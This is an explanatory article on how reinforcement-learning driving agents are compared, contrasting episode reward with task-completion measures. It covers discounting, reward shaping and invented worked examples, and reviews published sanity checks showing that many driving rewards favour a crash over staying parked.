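# Episode reward and task completion as measures for comparing autonomous driving agents

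## Rewards, episodes and evaluation scores in simulated driving

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. In research on autonomous driving, this happens mostly in simulators, where crashes do no damage and a car can repeat the same junction many times. To decide which of several trained programs drives best, many researchers compare the total reward each collects in a run. Others count how much of the task each one finishes, in laps, routes, or sectors (the fixed stretches into which a benchmark divides a track or route). The two methods can rank the same programs differently, partly because of how designers build the reward.

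Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns and highways with traffic, weather and a full set of car sensors. Racing simulators, such as the video game *Gran Turismo 7*, put the car on a closed track where the task is to complete laps, usually fast. NAVSIM is a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic. A planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the other road users follow their recorded motion regardless. Testing in CARLA or a racing game is normally closed-loop, so the agent's actions change what it observes next. *DriveReward* (2026), a paper on learned rewards for driving, classifies its NAVSIM results as open-loop, where the agent's actions have no such effect.

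### One pass through the loop

A driving simulator advances in short steps, commonly a tenth of a second or less. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be a camera image or a list of numbers such as speed, heading and distance from the lane centre. The agent, also called the policy in papers, is the program that turns this observation into steering, throttle and brake controls. The simulator applies the controls, moves the car and the traffic around it, and returns the next observation and a reward.

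An episode is one run of this cycle, from a start state until the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of time. Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes between termination and truncation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, an episode terminates when it reaches a success or failure state defined by the task. It is truncated when a time limit imposed from outside the task ends it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that such limits exist partly because an agent might otherwise wander in circles forever.

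The distinction matters when reading a results table because a car that sits still until time runs out avoids a crash without completing its route. *CORAL* (2026), a study of urban driving with LiDAR, ends evaluation episodes on arrival, on a collision, or after 250 seconds. It also has a separate rule for stationary cars, which ends the episode if the car stays below 0.15 metres per second for 30 seconds without a red light to justify the wait.

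Practice varies a good deal. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA and tabulated what ends an episode in each. They cite 58 papers under collision, 38 under reaching the goal, 29 under straying too far from the lane or path, and 28 under a timeout. (Their tables cite examples, so these figures are minimums.)

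The rule for ending an episode also affects how much reward a driver loses in a crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each simulated driver a random collision coefficient between 0 and 1. Hitting another vehicle ends the episode only for drivers whose coefficient is at least 0.5. Those drivers take the penalty and lose any reward they might have earned afterwards, while the rest take a smaller penalty and keep driving.

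### Episode reward and discounting

Episode reward is the plain sum of the rewards at every step of an episode:

$$G = r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

Much of the literature calls this the return. Learning algorithms, however, usually maximise a discounted version, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks without an end, and it favours agents that reach their goals sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that such an agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, that is two seconds.

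Two seconds is a small part of a drive that lasts several minutes. Under the same settings, a bonus for arriving ten seconds from now counts for $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of its undiscounted value. Many designers choose a $\gamma$ closer to 1. But even when researchers train and evaluate with the same reward function, they may well optimise the discounted sum and then report the undiscounted one.

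### The usual reward terms

The reward at each step is itself normally a sum, and each component is a reward term. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a compact example with four of them:

- progress, $\beta_d\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$, where $s_t$ is the car's position along the lane's centreline;
- speed, $\beta_s\, v/v_{\max}$, with $v_{\max}$ set at 80 km/h;
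- lane centering, $-\beta_c\, |y_t|/w_{\text{lane}}$, where $y_t$ is the sideways distance from the centre and $w_{\text{lane}}$ the width of the lane;
- a final amount, positive for completing the route and negative for a collision or for leaving the road.

The $\beta$s are weights that the designer picks. The progress and speed terms drop to zero if the car is travelling the wrong way.

A reward for arrival alone would define the task, but an untrained agent almost never completes a route. Nearly every early episode would earn the same reward, leaving the learning algorithm little to learn from, a problem known as sparse reward. A progress term gives the agent feedback at each step. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that designers often use speed or distance travelled to measure progress, and they point out that a car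 can earn either reward while driving away from its destination. They prefer distance along the planned route. One reward function in their review falls between rewarding only arrival and rewarding every step, with added bonuses at 40% and 60% of the way.

Lane-centering terms discourage wandering, and designers often pair them with a term that rewards pointing the car along the road. Action penalties discourage large or abrupt control inputs, mainly for passengers' comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that leave comfort out. They also note that penalizing hard braking may work against safety, which seems right, since a driver sometimes should brake hard.

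In its simplest form, the collision penalty is a fixed negative amount applied whenever the car hits something. This penalizes a scrape at walking pace as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with the car's speed or the square of its speed, and some add a term for time-to-collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course) to penalize near misses too.

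Some of these terms apply at most once per episode, while others can apply repeatedly. In *SceneFactory* (2026), a simulator for many cars at once, the penalty is 6 for a collision and 20 for touching the road edge, and either one ends the episode. The lane-keeping term has a weight of 0.08 and the idling penalty a weight of 0.05, but both can apply at any of up to 1,500 steps. The total of the small terms relative to the large ones therefore depends on how long the episode lasts.

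Delavari and colleagues show how common each kind of term is in work with CARLA.

| Reward term | What it does | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | penalises any crash | 72 |
| Speed control | rewards a desired speed | 59 |
| Deviation | penalises distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading alignment | rewards pointing along the lane or at the next waypoint | 31 |
| Goal reward | rewards reaching the destination | 26 |
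| Steering cost | penalises large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Travel | rewards forward movement towards the goal | 14 |

Reward functions in this literature include speed control more than twice as often as reaching the destination. An agent's total reward typically depends at least as much on how it drives as on whether it reaches its destination.

### Shaping

Reward shaping is reward that designers add to guide learning and that does not itself measure a desired outcome. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, contrast it with the true reward, which measures only outcomes, such as whether passengers arrive unhurt. Of the 19 publications on driving that they reviewed, 13 clearly included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the lane centre, not changing lanes, or steering straight. They argue that shaping is tempting because much of what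 makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end. Their advice, condensed from two standard textbooks, is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

The danger is that shaping can change which behaviour is best. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with an extra reward for making contact with the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over and never try to win. There is a known way to avoid this. Let $\Phi$ assign a number to every state, and let the shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ be

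$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discounted sum of these shaping rewards over an episode is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the terms for all intermediate states cancel. If $\Phi$ is zero in every terminal state, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every agent that starts in the same state, so the shaping cannot make a worse agent look better.

An agent earns an ordinary lane-centering bonus at every step it spends near the centre, so the bonus is not built from a potential $\Phi$. A potential-based bonus would reward the car for moving towards the centre and subtract roughly the same amount when it drifted away again.

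### Teaching an agent and comparing agents

A reward can therefore do two separate jobs. During training, it has to give the learning algorithm a signal it can learn from, even in the early stages when the agent can hardly keep the car on the road. In a comparison, it only has to rank the better driver first. Knox and colleagues define a performance metric in this second sense, as a function $J$ that scores each policy, so that $J(\pi_A) > J(\pi_B)$ means that $\pi_A$ is better by that metric. A designer can add terms to the training reward just to help the agent learn, and they do no harm if the agent ends up driving well. But if those terms stay in the score used to compare agents, agents get credit for satisfying them as if that were driving skill.

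Episode rewards are comparable only while their terms and weights stay fixed, which they seldom do during development. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) describes a racing-game agent whose reward weights change between rounds of training. One revision changed the weight on leaving the road from −10 to −20, so the same drive, with the same excursion onto the grass, would have had a lower total afterward. In the round before the revision, 66% of episodes succeeded, 29% ended off the road and about 5% ran out of time, and those percentages mean the same under either set of weights. The problem is worse in Sisask et al., where two cars on the same road at the same moment have different coefficients.

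Some researchers say that reward is not enough for comparing agents. *FAST* (2025), a study of racing agents, states that the reward alone "did not fully characterize the performance of the agents", and also reports average distance, laps and speed. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses progress along the track as a reward for time trials in *Gran Turismo 7*, but its evaluation measures include the fastest lap time and the number of laps that the agent failed to finish within 1,800 seconds.

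*Found-RL* (2026) reports return alongside the completion measures now usual for city driving. Success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, which varies between studies and in this paper is completing the episode. Route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the agent has driven. The driving score, also the main metric of the public CARLA leaderboard, multiplies route completion by a penalty factor for recorded infractions such as collisions and running red lights.

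Episode reward and task completion are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that stand in for the good driving designers want. Such proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy harder first improved the true objective and then made it worse.

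The law applies to evaluation scores once someone trains on them. NAVSIM's PDM Score (PDMS) is designed to compare planners and combines safety gates with progress, time-to-collision and comfort. *DriveReward* presents a model that predicts this score and uses the prediction as the training reward.

Delavari and colleagues found 95 different evaluation metrics in their survey. Reward or return is the most common, with 54 papers, ahead of success rate (44), collision rate (35), route completion (12) and driving score (11). Of the 54 papers listed under return, 34 do not appear under success rate. Each paper computes return from its own terms and weights, so a return of 500 in one paper and 300 in another would not show which car drove farther.

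## How reward terms add up over an episode

Because small per-step terms can apply many times in an episode, a list of weights does not show how much each term contributes to the total. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, give the weights of their whole reward, so a reader can do the arithmetic. Their agents learn to drive in two CARLA towns and then face two unfamiliar ones, on roads without traffic, at 20 control steps per second. These are the main terms:

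| Term | Amount | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the reference path | +50 per unit of progress | every step |
| Distance $d$ from the path, in metres | $-10\,d^2$, with $d$ capped at 1.5 | every step |
| Heading error $e$ | $-50\,e^2$, with $e$ capped at 0.5 | every step |
| Speed | −1 for each m/s above or below 5 m/s | every step |
| Near standstill (under 1 km/h) | −2, rising to −50 after 10 seconds | every step while it lasts |
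| Wrong lane, or off the road | −20 for each | every step while it lasts |
| Crossing a lane marking | −5 | each new crossing |
| Collision | −500 | ends the episode |
| Reaching the goal | +200 | ends the episode |

A car one metre off the path loses 10 points per step, or 200 per second, so two and a half seconds at that distance lowers the reward as much as a collision. A car that stands still in perfect alignment loses 5 points per step for its speed and another 2 for the standstill. The episode ends after ten seconds of standing still, when the car has lost about 1,400 points, nearly three times the collision penalty.

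The size of the progress term is harder to determine, because the paper defines progress without giving a unit. If progress runs from 0 to 1, completing the entire route adds 50, a tenth of the collision penalty. If progress is in metres, driving ten metres adds 500, as much as the collision penalty takes away. Metres seem more likely, because the reward function caps progress at 0.5 per step, which would be 10 m/s, twice the target speed. A car driving at the target speed would then earn 12.5 per step, enough to offset the penalty for driving a metre off-centre the whole way.

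### Distance, time and events

A reward of this type can be summed over an episode of $T$ steps and then sorted by what each part grows with:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_i w_i f_i(t) = w_p D + T\,\bar r + E$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the value of term $i$ at step $t$, and $w_i$ is its weight. $D$ is the distance gained along the route, and $w_p$ is the weight on progress. $\bar r$ is the average net amount per step from the terms that apply continuously, such as centering, speed and control effort. $E$ is the total of the one-off amounts for events such as crashing or finishing.

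Progress does not depend on time. The increments add up to the distance covered, so a car that creeps over 300 metres earns the same progress reward as one that races over them. $T$ appears only in the middle part. If $\bar r$ is positive, every extra step adds to the total, and researchers call the effect a survival bonus. If $\bar r$ is negative, every extra step costs something and an early end saves it. An agent that expects to pay 10 per step for the next 60 steps, with nothing to gain at the end, does better to take a penalty of 500 now. (Several published driving rewards do favour a crash over staying parked, as the next section shows.)

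The clearest evidence for this comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions classified as the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that one common formula for this reward can never be negative and another can never be positive, whatever the classifier has learned.

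The smallest example has three states. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. A detour goes from the second state back to the first and then repeats the expert's moves. With an ideal classifier, the reward would be about 0.3 for the move to the second state, 0.48 for the move to the goal and almost nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 0.77 and the detour 1.06. The agent therefore earns more by delaying its arrival at the goal, even though the step back itself earns almost nothing.

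*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same effect in trained agents on small navigation tasks. With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit and the agents never learned the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, a task that can end in several ways, negative rewards gave shorter episodes but a lower success rate than a reward that could be positive or negative.

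A bias of this kind can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to detect this. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early scores well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so a researcher who ran only the −1 task would mistake the bias for learning.

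Designers sometimes choose the sign of the reward deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task because the end of an episode generally means success in that task. A driving episode can end at the destination or in a crash, so neither sign reliably encourages good driving by itself.

### Three drivers on one track

This invented example uses round numbers to make the sums easy. A track is 1,000 metres long and divided into 10 equal sectors. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and an episode can last at most 1,000 steps. The reward is 0.1 per metre of progress, plus a centering bonus of up to 0.2 per step, minus a penalty for control actions. A crash subtracts 20 and ends the episode. Finishing the track also ends the episode but earns no bonus.

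Agent A drives the whole track in 500 steps but strays a little from the centre, earning 60% of the available centering bonus. Agent B stays almost perfectly centred but drives at only 3 m/s and covers 300 metres before time runs out. Agent C drives as fast as A and keeps closer to the centre, but crashes after 900 metres.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 500 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Progress | 100 | 30 | 90 |
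| Centering | 60% × 0.2 × 500 = 60 | 95% × 0.2 × 1,000 = 190 | 80% × 0.2 × 450 = 72 |
| Action cost | −30 | −10 | −18 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| **Episode reward** | **130** | **210** | **124** |
| **Full sectors driven** | **10** | **3** | **9** |

The agents rank B, A, C by episode reward but A, C, B by sectors completed. Agent B earned by far the highest reward despite covering less than a third of the track, and 190 of its 210 points came from the centering bonus. Agent C wrecked the car but scored only 6 points less than Agent A, the only agent that finished.

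The ranking depends on the centering weight, which a designer might well have picked by feel. Call it $w$. The totals are then

$$G_A = 70 + 300w, \qquad G_B = 20 + 950w, \qquad G_C = 52 + 360w$$

The same driving produces four different rankings, depending on $w$. Below about 0.054, the order is A, C, B, the same as by sectors. Between about 0.054 and 0.077, it is A, B, C. Above about 0.077, $650w > 50$, so B overtakes A and the order becomes B, A, C. Above 0.3, the crashed car also beats the one that finished, and the order becomes B, C, A.

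The time limit matters just as much. B earns 0.21 points per step, so at that pace it would have 105 points under a 500-step limit and come last. It passes A once the limit is above 619 steps. Even among agents that complete the task, this reward favours the slowest. Given enough time, B would finish the track after about 3,330 steps with roughly 700 points, more than five times A's total for the same ten sectors.

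A time penalty, which subtracts a constant $k$ from the reward at every step, cannot put A first. A overtakes B only when $k$ exceeds 0.16, but it falls below C once $k$ exceeds 0.12, because C's crash ends its episode 50 steps earlier than A's. A bonus for finishing works better, and here anything over 80 is enough. With a limit of 2,000 steps, however, B would earn 420 and the bonus would have to exceed 290, so the designer has to take the time limit into account when setting the bonus.

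Discounting produces yet another order. Suppose each agent's reward is spread evenly over its steps, apart from the crash penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted totals from the start line are then about 31 for C, 26 for A and 21 for B. C comes first because it earns the most per step while it is moving, and its crash is 45 seconds away, so the penalty of 20 is discounted to about 0.2. An agent trained to maximise the discounted sum would therefore learn to drive more like C, even though B has the highest undiscounted total.

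Real agents can look much like B. One of Khanzada and Kwon's variants averaged about 1 km/h and completed no routes in either test town. In one of those towns its mean distance from the reference path was 0.66 metres, slightly better than the 0.68 metres of an agent that completed 82.5% of its routes. Their reward charges for slowness, so it did not teach the variant to creep, and they put the collapse down to one of the variant's auxiliary training objectives. Its centering figure, taken alone, would still have suggested a competent driver. (A later section describes agents that wait at green lights.)

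### Shaping that cancels out

A designer who wants to encourage centering without rewarding agent B can use potential-based shaping, introduced in the previous section. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who also traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. Without discounting, each step adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and over an episode these additions telescope:

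$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The shaped total is therefore

$$G' = G + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Agents that start in the same state keep their ranking, provided that $\Phi(s_T)$ is the same however the episode ends. An agent also cannot raise its total shaping reward by driving in circles, though Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop may well earn positive shaping reward.

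*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the condition on the final state matters, using an example with two possible endings. One ending has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The other has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so the second is worth more for any discount factor above 10/99. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops in, even if it stops because of a time limit. A time limit can therefore turn almost any point on the road into a final state, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

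The progress term in the example also has the potential form, with $\Phi$ equal to 0.1 times the distance along the track, but its final potential is not zero. If it were set to zero, the last step would cancel all the progress reward earned until then, and every agent would end with the same progress total. That would be appropriate for a training hint, but a comparison needs the term to measure distance.

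There is a trap in the discounting as well. Designers normally build the shaping term with the training discount, as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If someone then adds up the rewards without discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. Even with a final potential of zero, the extra amount is

$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

which grows with the length of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential that averages 10, an episode of 1,000 steps loses about 100 points for no reason connected with driving. Shaping that is harmless in training can thus distort a table of episode rewards, and the safest course is to leave it out of the reported figure.

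A lane-centering bonus is direct shaping, in the terminology of *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, and its terms do not cancel over an episode. Let $c_t$ be how well centred the car is, from 0 to 1. The direct bonus is $0.2\,c_t$ at every step, which adds up to as much as $0.2\,T$ over $T$ steps. The potential-based version is $0.2\,(c_{t+1} - c_t)$, with $c$ taken as zero at the end, and it adds up to $-0.2\,c_0$ however long the car drives. If all three invented drivers start perfectly centred, this version gives A 69.8 points, C 51.8 and B 19.8, the same order as their sectors.

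No choice of $\Phi$ makes the direct bonus cancel in an undiscounted sum. When a car is parked in the middle of its lane, its state doesn't change between steps, so any potential difference is zero, but the car still receives the 0.2 bonus at each step.

Bahrpeyma explains that the 1999 theorem also has a converse: without further assumptions about the task, only the potential-based form is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. A centering bonus of another form may still be harmless on a particular track, but someone has to check. Knox and colleagues quote one harmful case from Jaritz and colleagues, who trained agents in a racing game. A fast line through a bend uses the full width of the road, but Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars drove imperfect lines partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center", as their reward encouraged.

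The theorem implies little about how quickly an agent learns. Bahrpeyma recounts a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for a simple algorithm with a table of value estimates, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. The potential is then an initial guess that experience can correct. This equivalence can fail with neural networks. In theory, adding a constant to the potential should make no difference, but in experiments it has affected how well shaping works.

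### When episode reward is a fair comparison

Comparing agents by reward can still be fair if every agent drives the same routes under the same reward function, time limit, termination rules and step length, and if the reward measures what the designers want. Step length matters because halving it to 0.05 seconds in the three-driver example would double the centering and action sums if their per-step amounts stayed the same, but would not change the progress sum. Yet when Knox and colleagues examined ten driving papers closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors.

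The last condition, that the reward should measure the objective, is the hardest to meet. If the aim is to cover distance without crashing, the centering and action terms in the example do not belong in the comparison. Without them, A has 100 points, C has 70 and B has 30, which is a sensible ranking. Someone must still judge whether a crash should deduct 20 points or 2,000, but that judgement is at least about outcomes. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both totals. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied in detail described such a separation.

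Agents trained with different survival bonuses can easily be compared by leaving the bonus out of the test score. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained simulated walking agents with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then tested all of them without it. The agents trained with a bonus of 1 did best. Without a bonus, a basic walking gait was too hard to discover, and with a bonus of 5, the algorithm learned to collect the bonus at the expense of the other reward terms. If each agent's test score had included its own training bonus, the agents trained with 5 would have received a larger bonus than the others for every step they stayed upright.

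A shared reward function can still favour one algorithm over another. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits the algorithm used for the tuning, so another algorithm trained on it later starts at a disadvantage.

Episode reward is most useful for showing whether learning works, since it is close to the quantity that the algorithm is designed to increase. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* plots it during training in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. The paper's agent, which practises partly inside a learned model of the road, approached a reward of 200 after 80,000 interactions. PPO, a standard algorithm without such a model, levelled off below 150 after 300,000. Both used the same simulator settings,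 so the curves are good evidence about the speed of learning.

Reward also helps to locate a fault, as Knox and colleagues point out in discussing papers that don't report it. Suppose training on the invented track produces agent B. At a centering weight of 0.2, B earns 210 points and A earns 130, so the algorithm has found the behavior with the higher reward, and the fault is in the reward itself. At a weight of 0.05, B would earn 67.5 and A 85. The better driving would then have earned more reward, and the fault would be in the algorithm for not finding it. The sector counts would be the same in both cases, so they could not show which fault had occurred.

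The MetaDrive paper also sets mean episode reward beside success rate for four versions of its agent, all on the same reward:

| Version | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | 176.5 | 17% |
| With lane and vehicle prediction | 193.6 | 33% |
| With vehicle motion data as well | 217.2 | 49% |
| The same, without reward and continuation prediction | 172.6 | 18% |

Mean reward and success rate agree on which version is best and which is second. They rank the bottom two differently, but by margins that are probably noise. They differ much more on the size of the gaps between versions. From the first version to the third, mean reward rises by 23% while the success rate nearly triples, presumably because a car that fails late in the route has already collected most of its reward. A reader who saw only the rewards would think the best agent was a modest improvement on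 the first, and wouldn't know that it still fails about half the time.

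## Testing whether a reward prefers the better drive

Researchers can test a reward function on paper before training an agent. They describe two drives, calculate the total reward for each, and check whether the better drive scores higher. Knox and colleagues built their survey around this comparison. It covers 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, 10 of which they studied closely, and presents eight sanity checks. The publications are now dated, but later reviews describe many of the same practices.

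| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour, and nobody has shown that this leaves the best policy unchanged |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other earns more |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages |
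| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until their agent drove well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the reward, discount factor, termination rules or step length |

Failing any of the first four tests means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. For instance, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car, but the designer can't simply delete one of them, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers wear from rough driving.

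### A crash against a parked car

A reward function is said to prefer the drive with the higher total reward. The preference test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable set of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision. In an example from his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox assigns +1 to each of four steps of progress and −1 to the crash, so the reward function prefers the crashed drive, 3 to 0. Knox calls the search for such mismatches "the most powerful method I'm aware of."

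To calculate a published reward for the drives, Knox and colleagues had to fill in details of the drives. They assumed that the successful stretches incurred no avoidable penalties and received about as much reward as good driving could. When they could not determine the route's length, they usually assumed 1 km. They added up the rewards without discounting.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA defines a reward with five terms. Each term is a weight times the change in a quantity since the previous step. The last two columns show these changes added up for a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route.

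| Quantity | Weight | Total change | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres covered on the shortest route | 1 | 500 | +500 |
| Speed in km/h | 0.05 | 60 | +3 |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 in the survey's account | −0.00002 | 1 (assumed total) | −0.00002 |
| Share of the car on the sidewalk | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the car in the other lane | −2 | 1 (all of it at impact) | −2 |

The total is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car and 1,003 for a car that reaches the destination. Wrecking the car lowers the total by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The lane term is weak for a different reason. It is based on changes in overlap, so a car loses 2 points when it moves into the other lane and regains them when it returns, however long it stayed there.

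One of the ten rewards was for a task in which collisions appeared impossible, so nine were left to test. Each row below is one reward, labelled by its task and year.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Urban driving with imitation, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
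| Highway driving, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Urban driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Urban driving with traffic lights, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Occluded intersections, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through crowds, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the last row, the survey's appendix prints −515.71. Its own formula gives about −2,342, the value behind the results it goes on to report.)

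Seven of the nine rewards prefer the crash. The racing game is a special case because it shouldn't be held to the safety standards of a public road. All seven include shaping and the two that pass do not, although with only nine rewards this could be a coincidence. A more direct explanation is that all seven favour a moving car over a stationary one at every step, through terms for speed or distance, and their collision penalties are too small to offset this. The two that pass don't reward movement itself, and they give a small penalty for each step and a large one for a collision.

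The same fault can affect a car that is already on the road. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the penalty for lack of progress builds up for long enough, waiting behind the obstacle lowers the reward more than hitting it does.

Newer rewards can fail too. Under the 2026 reward of Khanzada and Kwon, standing still until the episode ends is penalised nearly three times as much as a collision, so a car that drives perfectly and then crashes scores higher than one that stands still, whichever unit of progress they used. But this is a training reward, and they also report how many routes their agents complete.

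### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward needs to do more than rank the three drives correctly. In another of Knox's examples, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a car that succeeds on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the other averages 4 points, so it scores higher than a parked car, even though few people would use a taxi that crashed that often.

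The third sanity check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Let $p$ be the probability of success at which the two choices are worth the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

This is the indifference point. A car that succeeds more often than $p$ should drive, according to the reward, and a car that succeeds less often should stay where it is. To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert $p$ to kilometres per collision. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a route:

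$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length in km}$$

In the paper's example, an episode on a 1 km route has a total reward of −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for success. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.25, which means one success for every three crashes. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, an agent that collides every 0.83 km scores as well as one that stays parked.

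For the intersection reward in the table, $p$ is 0.835, or about five successes per crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is one collision every 0.11 km. The crowd-driving reward has $p = 0.962$ on a 40-metre route, which gives one collision every 1.02 km. The other seven rewards have no indifference point. With the CARLA totals, $p$ is about −1, because driving earns more than not driving even if every trip ends in a crash.

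For comparison with human driving, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions among American drivers. They also estimated a rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming 37 times the usual risk for that age, which gives roughly 2,000 km per collision. All nine rewards have thresholds that allow more frequent collisions than that. Even the strictest threshold, 1.02 km per collision, allows crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers' rate. The comparison is a little harsh because many minor scrapes that a simulator would count as collisions are never reported to the police, but that could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

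*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler reward: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A car that crashes and gets no further scores −0.75, which is correctly lower than a parked car's 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of reaching the goal is $0.75/1.75$, or 0.43, which corresponds to a collision every 1.25 route lengths. However, episodes continue after a collision, so a car that hits another vehicle once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, which is also higher than the parked car's score.

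### The car that learns not to move

To make the CARLA reward as strict as the drunk teenager's record, a designer would have to make a crashed drive total about −2 million on a 1 km route, where success earns 1,003 points and staying parked earns none. That penalty is enormous for a reward that gives one point per metre, and its effect on training is the main objection to the test. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so the algorithm would correctly learn that the agent's current driving is worse than not driving. The agent might then settle on staying still and never gather the experience it needs to improve.

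Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think designers can get around it. One way is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Another is to treat leniency as temporary shaping, starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They point out that a penalty lenient enough for a beginner will be too lenient later, so no fixed weight suits the whole of training. In their view, the true reward specifies the task and should not change just because the driver is still bad at it.

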